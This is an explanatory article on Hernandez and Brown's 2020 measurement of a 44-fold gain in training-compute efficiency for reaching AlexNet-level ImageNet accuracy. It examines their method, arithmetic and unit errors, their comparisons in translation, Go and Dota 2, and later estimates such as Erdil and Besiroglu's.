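# Hernandez and Brown (2020): the 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet

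## What the paper measured, and why it held performance fixed

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* in May 2020. Its main result concerns a single task, recognising what photographs show. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019, researchers could match the accuracy that the neural network AlexNet reached in 2012 with 44 times less training computation. By their estimate, the computation needed had halved every 16 months. A companion post on OpenAI's website, "AI and Efficiency", summarised the result, and forecasters including Ajeya Cotra later used the rate.

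ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labeled photographs. The yearly contest that began in 2010 used a smaller set with 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 contest by a wide margin. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) quotes an email in which the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun recalled an error of 15% "when everyone else gets 25%". Hernandez and Brown's OpenAI paper uses a target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of an open-source re-implementation of AlexNet, which is easier to reach than the 83.0% reported in the original AlexNet paper.

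To train a network, a program repeatedly feeds it images, compares its predictions with the labels and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and AlexNet's training took 90 epochs. Processing each image takes floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs in the run. (Engineers also write FLOPS for operations per second, which is a speed, but here a FLOP is always one operation.) A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance.

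### The trouble with accuracy records

Machine-learning researchers usually report progress as a new record, such as one more percentage point of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and ignore how much computation the training took. Hernandez and Brown objected that nobody can add up such records. The units differ by task, with accuracy for images, BLEU points for translation and Elo ratings for games. Even within one unit, gains of the same size can represent different achievements. Going from 89% to 94% accuracy removes a little under half of the errors, while going from 94.99% to 99.99% cuts them 500-fold. Benchmarks also become obsolete, and faster than they used to. By the paper's count, machines took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months to make GLUE, a set of language tests, obsolete.

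A worse problem for measuring algorithmic progress is that a record score can reflect bigger budgets as well as better methods. A laboratory that spends enough can beat last year's score with the same algorithm. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to an earlier OpenAI analysis that Hernandez and Brown cite.

Efficiency is easier to measure for sorting algorithms than for machine learning models. Every correct sorting algorithm returns the same list, so only the amount of computation is left to compare, and that depends on the length of the list, n. Quicksort, a common method, takes about n log n operations on average, while many other methods take n². For a million items, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 million operations versus a trillion.

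Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed because neural networks give approximate answers, and there is no good measure of how hard it is to recognise a dog, as there is with the problem size n for traditional algorithms. They took AlexNet as the baseline, set a threshold of 79.1% accuracy, and measured how much training compute each later network needed to reach it. The result is a ratio of two FLOP counts, which means the same thing for translation or Go as for photographs.

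The method can measure progress only after somebody has reached the threshold, so AlexNet itself scores 1.0. Getting the methods of 2011 to 79.1% might have taken an enormous amount of compute, but the 44-fold figure doesn't include AlexNet's improvement over them. Hernandez and Brown think that first-time achievements like this are probably the larger part of progress.

### Why training FLOPs

Holding performance fixed, Hernandez and Brown counted the compute used for training rather than for inference, the running of a finished model, because they cared more about which systems people can produce than about what those systems cost to operate. An economist might well choose inference, since it dominates the total cost of a successful product. On this task the choice may not matter much, because five years after AlexNet, a smaller network called ShuffleNet matched its performance with 18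 times less inference compute, a doubling of efficiency every 15 months.

Hernandez and Brown chose operations over parameters because, in their experience, the supply of operations limited research more than memory or communication between chips did. Reductions in parameters and in operations can differ greatly. The title of the 2016 paper on SqueezeNet, a compact network, advertises AlexNet-level accuracy with 50 times fewer parameters, but in Hernandez and Brown's data, a version of SqueezeNet needs only about 3.6 times less training compute than AlexNet.

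Efficiency could also be measured in time or money, and a public competition recorded both. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* ranked entries by the time and the cloud rental cost needed to train a classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. In March 2020, the last month it took entries, a team at Alibaba Cloud did this in 2 minutes 38 seconds on 16 machines, for $14.42. The same team trained the same model on one such machine in 21 minutes 38 seconds, for $7.43. The 16-machine run was about eight times faster but cost about twice as much, which shows that training time depends heavily on how many machines someone is willing to rent.

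Hernandez and Brown grant that institutions eventually care about dollars, and they report that the DAWNBench cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. They mistakenly date the cheap run to September 2017. Stanford DAWN's results date the expensive run to October 2017 and the cheap one to September 2018, still only eleven months later. At nearly the same accuracy, the compute that Hernandez and Brown counted fell 10-fold in about four years. Much of the 184-fold drop must therefore come from something other than algorithms. The candidates they name are better chips, lower cloud prices, and programs that use more of a chip's capacity.

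The individual entries show this mixture. In October 2017 the Stanford group entered two runs of the same network, ResNet-152, on different graphics processors and with different software. One cost $2,323.39 and the other $1,112.64. The fall in cost is 184-fold measured from the more expensive run, but 88-fold measured from the cheaper one. Google's entries with a smaller network, ResNet-50, on its own Cloud TPU chips went from $82.07 in March 2018 to $12.60 that September. Dividing cost by hours gives a rent of about $6.60 an hour in March and $4.60 in September. The lower hourly price therefore accounts for a factor of 1.4 in that 6.5-fold fall, and shorter training accounts for the remaining factor of 4.5.

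A FLOP count is useful because it doesn't depend on the chip's speed or rental price. But it also leaves out some software gains, such as lower-precision arithmetic and better GPU code, which Hernandez and Brown list among the reasons 44 could be too low.

### From a factor to a yearly rate

A factor means little without the period over which it accrued. If the compute for a fixed performance falls by a factor F in T months, it has halved log₂ F times, so

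halving time = T / log₂ F, and yearly factor = 2^(12 / halving time).

The halving time of compute equals the doubling time of efficiency. The 44-fold gain since AlexNet is about 5.46 doublings (log₂ 44), which over seven years, or 84 months, gives a halving time of 15.4 months. The published figure of 16 months is slightly slower. At that rate, efficiency grows by 2^(12/16), or about 1.68×, a year, which compounds to 38-fold over seven years rather than 44-fold. The length of the period matters more than this rounding. One table in the paper lists the AlexNet comparison as six years long, and a 44-fold gain in six years would mean a halving time of 13 months.

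OpenAI's post sets the 16 months beside the doubling times of other technologies. The last two columns here follow from the formula.

| Trend | Doubling time | Factor per year | Factor over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 10 months | 2.30 | 338 |
| Training to AlexNet-level accuracy | 16 months | 1.68 | 38 |
| Moore's Law | 2 years | 1.41 | 11.3 |
| Solar energy | 6 years | 1.12 | 2.2 |

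Moore's Law was originally Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about the number of components on a chip. Hernandez and Brown use the name for a doubling every two years in the computation that a dollar buys. Seven years contain 3.5 such doublings, and 2^3.5 is about 11.3, so they compare their 44-fold gain with an 11-fold gain from hardware. They extrapolated the 11-fold figure from the historical trend rather than measuring how chips improved between 2012 and 2019. They acknowledge in a footnote to the post that the trend had recently slowed, so the real hardware gain may have been smaller.

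The 11-fold gain from hardware is separate from the 44-fold gain from algorithms. The 44 is a ratio of operation counts, and a faster chip performs the same number of operations sooner or more cheaply. Multiplying the two gains gives about 500 (44 × 11.3), so if Moore's Law had held throughout, a training run that cost $1,000 in 2012 would have cost about $2 in 2019.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. By the AlexNet figures, one FLOP in 2019 did as much as 44 FLOPs in 2012. Hernandez and Brown compare this conversion to adjusting dollars for inflation, though a FLOP, unlike a dollar, gains value over time.

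### Earlier measurements of the same kind

Researchers had compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware before. A 2013 report by Grace, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, covers Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula), chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, mixed-integer programming, and some machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Much of this rests on judgement. Chess programs had improved by some fifty Elo rating points a year, for example, and Grace estimated how many points each doubling of hardware adds, then attributed the rest, about half, to software.

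In machine learning, Grace found "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy", but this trend depends on the unit of measurement. Grace warned that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy might have shown a different trend.

Grace also advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic, because people write about problems that are improving fast, and having a good benchmark may speed up progress on a problem. For example, satisfiability solvers in recent competitions had improved by 5 to 15% a year, while surveys on problems picked afterwards showed much faster progress. The same caution applies to ImageNet, which Hernandez and Brown chose in 2020, knowing how much the field had improved on it.

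Still, later work supports the broad comparison. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) compared modern satisfiability solvers on 20-year-old computers with 20-year-old solvers on modern ones, and found that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews earlier studies and reports that rates of progress differ widely between fields but are often equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years. The 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown found is within that range.

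The fastest precedent in the OpenAI paper comes from mixed-integer programming, which searches for the best solution to planning problems, such as which coal mines to close, where some quantities must be whole numbers. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Robert Bixby (2012) ran twelve releases of the commercial solver CPLEX on 1,892 real-world problems, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. The last release, from 2007, was more than 29,000 times faster than the first, from 1991. Later releases of another solver, Gurobi, added a factor of 16.2. The product is about 470,000, which Hernandez and Brown round to 500,000 and convert into a doubling every 13 months over 21 years. Moore's Law gives a factor of about 1,500 over the same period.

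Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. The way he calculated the number deserves as much suspicion. Hernandez and Brown say it is based on the total time spent on all the problems, but Bixby compared each release of CPLEX only with the one before it, averaged the speed ratios over the problems that at least one of the two had solved, and multiplied the averages together. A direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 releases, cited by Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found a 67.9-fold speed-up. The time limit probably explains much of the gap between the two figures. The 1991 release solved only 15% of the problems within 30,000 seconds, and analysts usually record a failure as if the solver had finished exactly at the limit, which makes the old software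 look faster than it was.

Koch and colleagues ran their own comparison of solvers from around 2001 and from 2020, and credited algorithms with a speed-up of about 50 times on mixed-integer problems and hardware with about 20. A 50-fold gain in two decades is a doubling every three and a half years, much slower than every 13 months. They consider even the 50-fold figure a large underestimate of algorithmic progress, because many problems that now take seconds were beyond the old solvers in any reasonable time. They add that a tester can get any speed-up by including more problems that the old software cannot solve and allowing more time. Hernandez and Brown's method prevents this because they count from the first network that reached the threshold, and every later network in the comparison reaches it too, so they never have to use a time limit in place of the result of a failed run.

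## How the 44-fold figure was calculated

Researchers seldom publish how a network's accuracy rose during training, so Hernandez and Brown had to retrain most of the networks to learn when each one passed 79.1%. They mainly used the example models that come with PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, and added open-source versions of MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two families of small networks meant for phones. The comparison covers 16 networks, from AlexNet in 2012 to EfficientNet-b0 in 2019. The procedure runs as follows:

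1. Train the network with nearly default settings and check its top-5 accuracy as training proceeds.
2. Note the first epoch at which it does at least as well as the fully trained AlexNet.
3. Multiply the number of epochs so far by the number of images in an epoch and by the FLOPs spent on each image.
4. Count the network as a record-setter if it needed less compute than every earlier one.

The 44-fold figure is AlexNet's compute divided by that of the last record-setter, EfficientNet-b0.

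### Training the networks

Hernandez and Brown trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a network's parameters after each small batch of images, in this case 256. A full run lasted 90 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at 0.1 for most networks and at 0.01 for two older designs. For AlexNet, they followed the original schedule, which cut the rate tenfold every 30 epochs. For the other networks, they lowered the rate smoothly by a total factor of 1,000, a change that often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

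They did little tuning beyond this. They varied the starting rate and the total reduction on one network, ResNet-18, and the suggested values performed best. Most of the retrained networks ended close to the accuracy of the PyTorch versions, but a few fell short of the accuracy reported in their original papers. ShuffleNet v1 put the right label first for 64.6% of images, compared with 67.6% in its paper. The networks that fell short probably also reached the threshold late, which would understate their efficiency. This would affect the middle of the trend but not the 44-fold figure, which depends only on the two end points.

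Hernandez and Brown did not train the model at the later end point, EfficientNet-b0, themselves. Mingxing Tan, one of EfficientNet's two designers at Google, told them that it took four epochs to reach AlexNet's accuracy. For this run, Tan shortened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, from five epochs to one. With the longer warm-up, the rate would still have been climbing in the fourth epoch, so the model would probably have taken longer to reach that accuracy.

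Hernandez and Brown do not specify Tan's other settings. The training recipe Tan and Le (2019) published in *EfficientNet* differs considerably from the one above. It uses a different optimizer (RMSProp), automatically chosen distortions of the training images, and a technique that randomly skips layers during training. Tan and Le credit their results partly to "better training settings that are customized for EfficientNet". If Tan used those settings here, some of the 44-fold gain comes from the recipe rather than the network. That would still be algorithmic progress, but the other 15 networks did not have the same advantage.

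### The arithmetic for AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0

AlexNet needs all 90 epochs, because the threshold is its own final accuracy. (This makes the result sensitive to when AlexNet's designers chose to stop.) An epoch has 1.28 million images, and the appendix to the paper lists 0.77 billion operations per image for AlexNet and 0.39 billion for EfficientNet-b0. So:

AlexNet: 90 × 1.28 million × 0.77 billion × 3 = 2.66 × 10^17 FLOPs

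EfficientNet-b0: 4 × 1.28 million × 0.39 billion × 3 = 6.0 × 10^15 FLOPs

The ratio is 44.4.

The formula printed in the appendix omits the factor of 3, though the numbers there include it. The factor is needed because the per-image figures cover only the forward pass, in which the network computes its prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, since each layer needs one calculation for its own parameters and another for the error signal that goes back to the layer before it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured this 2:1 ratio in a simple network, except in the first layer, where the two passes took the same amount of computation because there is no earlier layer to send a signal to.

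The appendix also labels its results with the wrong unit. The heading says "teraflop/s-days", but the entries, 266.1 for AlexNet and 6.0 for EfficientNet-b0, are in units of 10^15 FLOPs. One teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOPs, so taking the heading literally would overstate the compute 86-fold. The correct values are 3.1 and 0.069 teraflop/s-days, which also appear in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of efficiency records. Neither error changes the ratio, because each affects both networks equally.

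A third problem, which Hernandez and Brown do not mention, is that THOP, the PyTorch tool they used, appears to count each multiply-add as one FLOP instead of two. A multiply-add, the main operation in neural networks, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The confusion may have arisen because an early release of the tool, *pytorch-OpCounter*, labelled its counts "FLOPs". Ultralytics, which maintains a later version, describes the same kind of count as multiply-accumulate operations.

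OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis of growth in training compute, did include the factor of 2. It gives AlexNet 5.4 teraflop/s-days, compared with 3.1 in the 2020 paper. It also estimates AlexNet's compute from the hardware, as two graphics processors running for five and a half days at an assumed third of their top speed, which gives 5.8 teraflop/s-days. This is closer to the doubled count, though OpenAI warns that the hardware method can easily be off by a factor of two.

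The ratio is unaffected if both end points count a multiply-add as one operation instead of two. If only one of them did, the true gain would be 22-fold or 88-fold. The EfficientNet figure of 0.39 billion comes from Tan and Le's paper, not from THOP, so its convention needs checking. A separate counting tool, *flops-counter.pytorch* (2018), lists 0.72 billion multiply-adds for AlexNet and 0.41 billion for EfficientNet-b0. Both published figures are therefore multiply-adds, and the factor of 2 cancels. With this tool's counts the gain would be about 40-fold, so the second digit of "44" depends on the counting software. The absolute compute is double the published numbers, or about 5.3 × 10^17 FLOPs for AlexNet and 1.2 × 10^16 for EfficientNet-b0.

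Counting in whole epochs adds some more imprecision, which matters far more for a run of four epochs than for one of 90. If EfficientNet-b0 passed the threshold halfway through its fourth epoch, the actual gain was 51-fold. If it had narrowly missed the threshold and needed a fifth epoch, the paper would have reported a 36-fold gain.

### The record-setters and the other ten

Six networks held the record at some point. Since the number of images is constant, compute is proportional to epochs times operations per image. The gain over AlexNet is therefore the product of the gain from needing fewer epochs and the gain from needing fewer operations per image.

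| Network | Date | Epochs | Billion multiply-adds per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer operations per image | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
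| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Models that needed fewer epochs often needed more operations per image, and vice versa. GoogLeNet needs 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but learns in an eleventh of the epochs. ShuffleNet v1 needs very few operations per image but takes three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet. The gain in the last step, from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0, came entirely from a fivefold drop in epochs. Operations per image rose 2.8-fold, which left a net gain of 1.8-fold. That gain depends on the four-epoch figure from Tan's run, the number in the table that depends most on training settings.

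Progress was also less steady than a halving every 16 months suggests. For two and a half years after GoogLeNet, no network in the comparison needed less compute. Then the compute needed fell by more than half with MobileNet v1, and nearly halved again within three months.

Several of the ten networks that never held the record were important advances in accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 92.8% top-5 accuracy in Hernandez and Brown's run, against 88.0% for GoogLeNet, but it needed almost twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's level. Two networks needed more compute than AlexNet itself, VGG-11 by 38% and Wide ResNet-50 by 16%. Both reached AlexNet's level in far fewer epochs than AlexNet did (12 and 7), but they used more than ten times as many operations per image.

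Hernandez and Brown also plotted accuracy against compute over the whole of training. VGG-11 was less accurate than AlexNet at every amount of compute they could compare, although its final accuracy was higher. ResNet-50 was more accurate than VGG-11 throughout, and GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet. Unlike a comparison at a single threshold, these curves show whether a network is more efficient at every accuracy level or only at the chosen one.

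### Which techniques get the credit

Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold gain to sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections, architecture search and choosing a network of the right size. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is thin. A careful study would control for the network's size and run ablations, which remove one technique at a time from a successful network. They did a few ablations but relied mostly on the explanations of the networks' designers, who have an incentive to emphasise whatever is new in their work.

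Sparsity means leaving out many of the possible connections between layers. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, and ShuffleNet's designers credited a sparser form of a common operation. Hernandez and Brown therefore think it reasonable to attribute at least a 4.3-fold gain, which is all of GoogLeNet's improvement, to sparsity. The table alone is weak support for this, because the obvious benefit of a sparser network is fewer operations per image, and GoogLeNet needs more of them than AlexNet. Sparsity may have made a larger network practical, but GoogLeNet also differs from AlexNet in other ways, and Hernandez and Brown did not separate the effects.

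Fewer operations don't always mean less time. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) found that, on one graphics processor, EfficientNet-b0 processed 510 images a second and ResNet-50 processed 536, although EfficientNet-b0 needs about a tenth of the operations. Those speeds are for running trained networks, not for training them, but they suggest that a 44-fold reduction in operations may not mean a 44-fold reduction in training time.

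Batch normalization rescales the values that pass through a network so that they stay in a standard range. Its inventors reported that it cut the operations needed to match the Inception network 14-fold. But sparsity accounts for a factor of 4.3 in ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain, which leaves only a factor of 5.8 for batch normalization and residual connections together. The separate gains therefore don't multiply, at least not across different networks and accuracy levels. Hernandez and Brown tried to measure the effect of batch normalization directly by training a ShuffleNet without it, but the network didn't learn at all. They suspect that it needed more careful starting values for its parameters. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The only evidence Hernandez and Brown have for their contribution is that ShuffleNet and EfficientNet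 both use them.

In the cleanest experiment, Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 in depth, width and image resolution, using proportions from Tan and Le's work. The smaller network reached AlexNet-level accuracy with 2.1 times less compute, because the original was built for 93% accuracy and was larger than a 79% target required.

EfficientNet-b0's 1.8-fold gain over ShuffleNet v2 came from learning in fewer epochs. The gain is credited to architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs, but Tan and Le set up their search to find designs with high accuracy and few operations per image. The training settings could therefore explain part of the gain.

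The 44-fold figure also leaves out the compute used to search for the architecture, since Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that an earlier search, which trained 12,800 networks, used 22 petaflop/s-days (22,000 teraflop/s-days), more than 100,000 times the compute of the EfficientNet-b0 run. Tan and Le's search may have used much less, and many users can share the result, but the saving is considerably smaller for whoever runs the search.

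### Translation, Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown applied the same idea to three other tasks, though with less data. They combined published compute estimates with information on how far into its training run the newer system matched the older one's performance, and did not retrain any models.

For translation from English to French, the threshold was the score of Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, on a standard test called WMT'14. The challenger was the Transformer, the 2017 design that later language models build on. Its smaller version used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs in total and, according to its designers, matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. Seq2Seq had used 4.0 × 10^19, so the gain is

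4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

in three years, a doubling every six months.

Hernandez and Brown cite OpenAI's 2018 analysis for Seq2Seq's compute, but that analysis gives about 8 × 10^18 FLOPs, a fifth of what they use. They probably counted five networks that translated together, since the public list of records labels the entry "Seq2Seq (Ensemble)". Counting only one would reduce the gain from 61-fold to 12-fold. If reaching the threshold score required all five networks, 61-fold is correct, but much of that gain comes from replacing five networks with one.

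A second translation comparison gives a smaller gain over a shorter time. The larger Transformer matched GNMT, a Google translation system from the year before, about 68% of the way through a training run of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs. GNMT took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, so the gain was 9-fold, with a doubling time of four months.

In Go, AlphaZero needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, to reach the same performance roughly a year later. AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute, and it matched AlphaGo Zero's performance after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps, so the gain is 4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000, or 7.9.

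The Dota 2 comparison is the weakest. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at this video game in April 2019, trained for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. During that time the publisher kept changing the game, and OpenAI's team kept changing the training code and adding game features. Starting again after each change would have been too expensive, so about every two weeks the team transferred the partly trained network to the new setup, a process they called surgery. They later trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch on the final version, and it reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute.

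Some of that saving came from having a fixed target, and Hernandez and Brown say they can't determine how much. The timing is also uncertain, because their paper puts the rerun two months later and gives a doubling time of 25 days, while OpenAI's post says three months, which would make the doubling time 39 days.

Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota 2 rates belong to "a different regime" from those for images and translation, since they cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of a single group. A team that has just built something for the first time can often rebuild it with less compute within months, but there is little reason to expect gains to continue at that pace. Still, they point out that Go would need only another 3-fold gain over the following five years to overtake the rate for images.

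### The public list of records

OpenAI planned to continue these measurements. In the 2020 post, Hernandez and Brown said they believed there were records they didn't know about, and invited researchers to submit them to a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. The repository covered image recognition and translation, with two thresholds for each. Anyone could propose an entry by adding the numbers and the supporting calculation. Entries for the image thresholds could use only ImageNet as training data.

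OpenAI created the repository on 13 April 2020 and, as of January 2025, had last updated it on 1 June 2020. Other users had made 27 copies of it, usually the first step in an outside submission, but the list never received an entry for any network published after EfficientNet in May 2019. Nobody corrected an obvious inconsistency in the list either. For ResNet-50-level accuracy, it gives 17 teraflop/s-days for the old network and 0.75 for the new one, a 23-fold reduction, but it states the reduction factor as 10.

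## How the figure changes with the recipe, the threshold and the baseline

The 44-fold figure comes from comparing two training runs, so it can change with how each network is trained, what accuracy both have to reach, and which network is the baseline. Hernandez and Brown tested some of these choices, and their published data are detailed enough to test several more.

### The training recipe

AlexNet had reached 78.8% top-5 accuracy by epoch 62 of 90. The last 28 epochs took almost a third of its training compute and added only 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown point out that if AlexNet's designers had stopped at epoch 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. That figure is 44 × 62/90, with EfficientNet-b0's four epochs left unchanged. The halving time would rise less, from 15.4 to 17.1 months, because it depends on the logarithm of the gain.

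AlexNet's stepped learning-rate schedule probably explains the long flat stretch. Accuracy tends to jump just after each tenfold cut in the learning rate and then barely move. Epoch 62 comes just after the second cut. Hernandez and Brown saw no simple way to correct for this. Anyone repeating the measurement could at least report the gain at a few thresholds slightly below the baseline's final accuracy.

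The newer networks had a similar problem. On the stepped schedule, many of them reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut, so the measurement mostly reflected when the learning rate fell. Hernandez and Brown therefore switched to the smooth schedule, which made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. GoogLeNet needed 8 epochs on the smooth schedule. If it was among those that needed 31 on the stepped schedule, its gain over AlexNet there was only 1.1-fold, not 4.3-fold. Under the same assumption, ShuffleNet v2's gain was 16-fold instead of 25-fold.

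It's unclear how much keeping the stepped schedule hurt AlexNet, because smoothing mainly speeds up early learning and AlexNet's result comes from the end of its training. A clearer problem is that Hernandez and Brown chose the schedule in 2020 and applied it to networks from 2014 onwards, so GoogLeNet's record for September 2014 partly reflects a choice nobody had made by then. This affects the 44-fold end point less, because Tan trained EfficientNet-b0 separately.

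Other choices probably make the figure too low. Designers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, so only AlexNet's designers were, in effect, tuning for AlexNet-level accuracy. Tuning the newer networks for this target could only increase their gains. Hernandez and Brown also believe that their copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original, which would make the baseline stronger than the 2012 network.

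Leaving out EfficientNet avoids the uncounted compute of its architecture search and the uncertainty about Tan's settings. The last model to set a record is then ShuffleNet v2, with a 25-fold gain by the end of June 2018. That is 4.64 doublings in 73 months, or a halving time of 15.7 months, almost the same as with EfficientNet.

The end date affects the estimate more. In early April 2017, just before MobileNet v1 appeared, GoogLeNet held the record with its 4.3-fold gain, and the same formula would have given a halving time of about 28 months. Three months later, after ShuffleNet v1, it would have given 14 months. Only six networks set records in seven years, so a single new one can halve the estimate.

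### The accuracy threshold

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate would depend heavily on the chosen accuracy, so they made a second, less thorough comparison using ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. A slightly larger EfficientNet, b1, reached that accuracy after 71 epochs. They report a 10-fold gain and a halving time of 17 months, and say they were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months for AlexNet-level accuracy.

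The published numbers don't support such a close match. A 10-fold gain over the four years Hernandez and Brown state means the compute needed halved every 14 months. A halving time of 17 months would require a period of 4.7 years. They count only three and a half years when they compare the inference compute of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b0, which Tan and Le published in the same paper as b1. The compute entries in OpenAI's public list imply a 23-fold gain, which over four years would mean a halving every 11 months. Progress at the higher threshold was therefore probably at least roughly as fast as at the lower one, but the check can't show that the rate was the same. The two comparisons also aren't independent, since both end with an EfficientNet and rely on training results from its designers.

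Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the rate without fixing a threshold. They collected 124 image classifiers, with at most three from any one paper, and compared their accuracy, training compute, training data and publication dates. They excluded re-implementations of older networks, as well as networks found by architecture search, such as EfficientNet. Most papers don't report training compute, so they estimated it from the operations per image and the number of epochs, or from GPU time, often assuming the chips ran at 30% of their top speed.

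Their measure of performance is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's single best guess is correct. They model it as the product of two S-shaped curves, each running from 0 to 1. One rises with effective compute and the other with effective data, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute is

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute).

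A year of algorithmic progress therefore does as much as some fixed multiplication of the compute, and

halving time in years = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year.

With Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates of 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, this gives about 8 months. They report 8.95 months, the average over repeated resampling of their data, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the two results don't contradict each other. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, acknowledges this in a footnote.

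The interval is wide partly because very different coefficients fit the data almost equally well. To keep the estimates realistic, Erdil and Besiroglu had to add prior assumptions that favour small coefficients. They also assumed a constant rate of progress and warn that they can't tell from their data whether it was constant.

They used the same model to divide the credit for better accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the three change, so they averaged over every possible order (the Shapley value method). Algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 31% from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, a later network trained with far more compute and data.

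#### Does the threshold explain the difference?

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their halving time is shorter than 16 months. The first is that AlexNet-level accuracy is an easy target. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to save little. For a hard target, the old network might need an enormous amount of compute, or might never get there. They calculated the halving time at five levels:

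| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

They conclude from this that the choice of threshold can change the estimate about tenfold. But nearly all of that variation comes from the last row. Between thresholds of 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third.

The accuracy in the last row is also higher than their model can reach with the standard ImageNet training set. The compute curve never exceeds 1, so even with unlimited compute, accuracy can't exceed the value of the data curve. For 1.28 million training images, the published coefficients give a ceiling of 85.6% in 2012 and 87.8% in 2022. The same coefficients closely reproduce the other four rows. As the target approaches the ceiling, the compute an older method needs grows without limit, and the calculated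 halving time shrinks towards zero. The figure of 0.67 months therefore reflects the shape of the fitted curve near its limit more than any observed rate of progress.

The threshold doesn't explain the gap between 9 and 16 months either. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's top-1 accuracy at about 63%. At a 60% threshold, their model gives 7.7 months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's figure for AlexNet-level performance. The gap must have another cause, such as the choice of networks, the way the studies estimated compute, or the large uncertainty in the regression.

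#### Does retraining hide software gains?

Erdil and Besiroglu's second reason is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern tools, so the old networks also benefited from better GPU libraries such as cuDNN. They argue that the comparison therefore hides some of the progress. This would be a good objection if Hernandez and Brown had measured hours or dollars, but they counted operations. AlexNet would have taken longer to run on 2012 software, but its FLOP count would have been the same, apart from small differences in how the libraries carry out each operation.

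Erdil and Besiroglu could themselves capture gains from faster GPU code only for networks whose compute they inferred from GPU time. A better library shortens the training run, so if the assumed chip utilization stays at 30%, the FLOP estimate comes out too low, which looks like algorithmic progress. Retraining can hide progress in other ways, though. For example, the AlexNet copy used better initial values.

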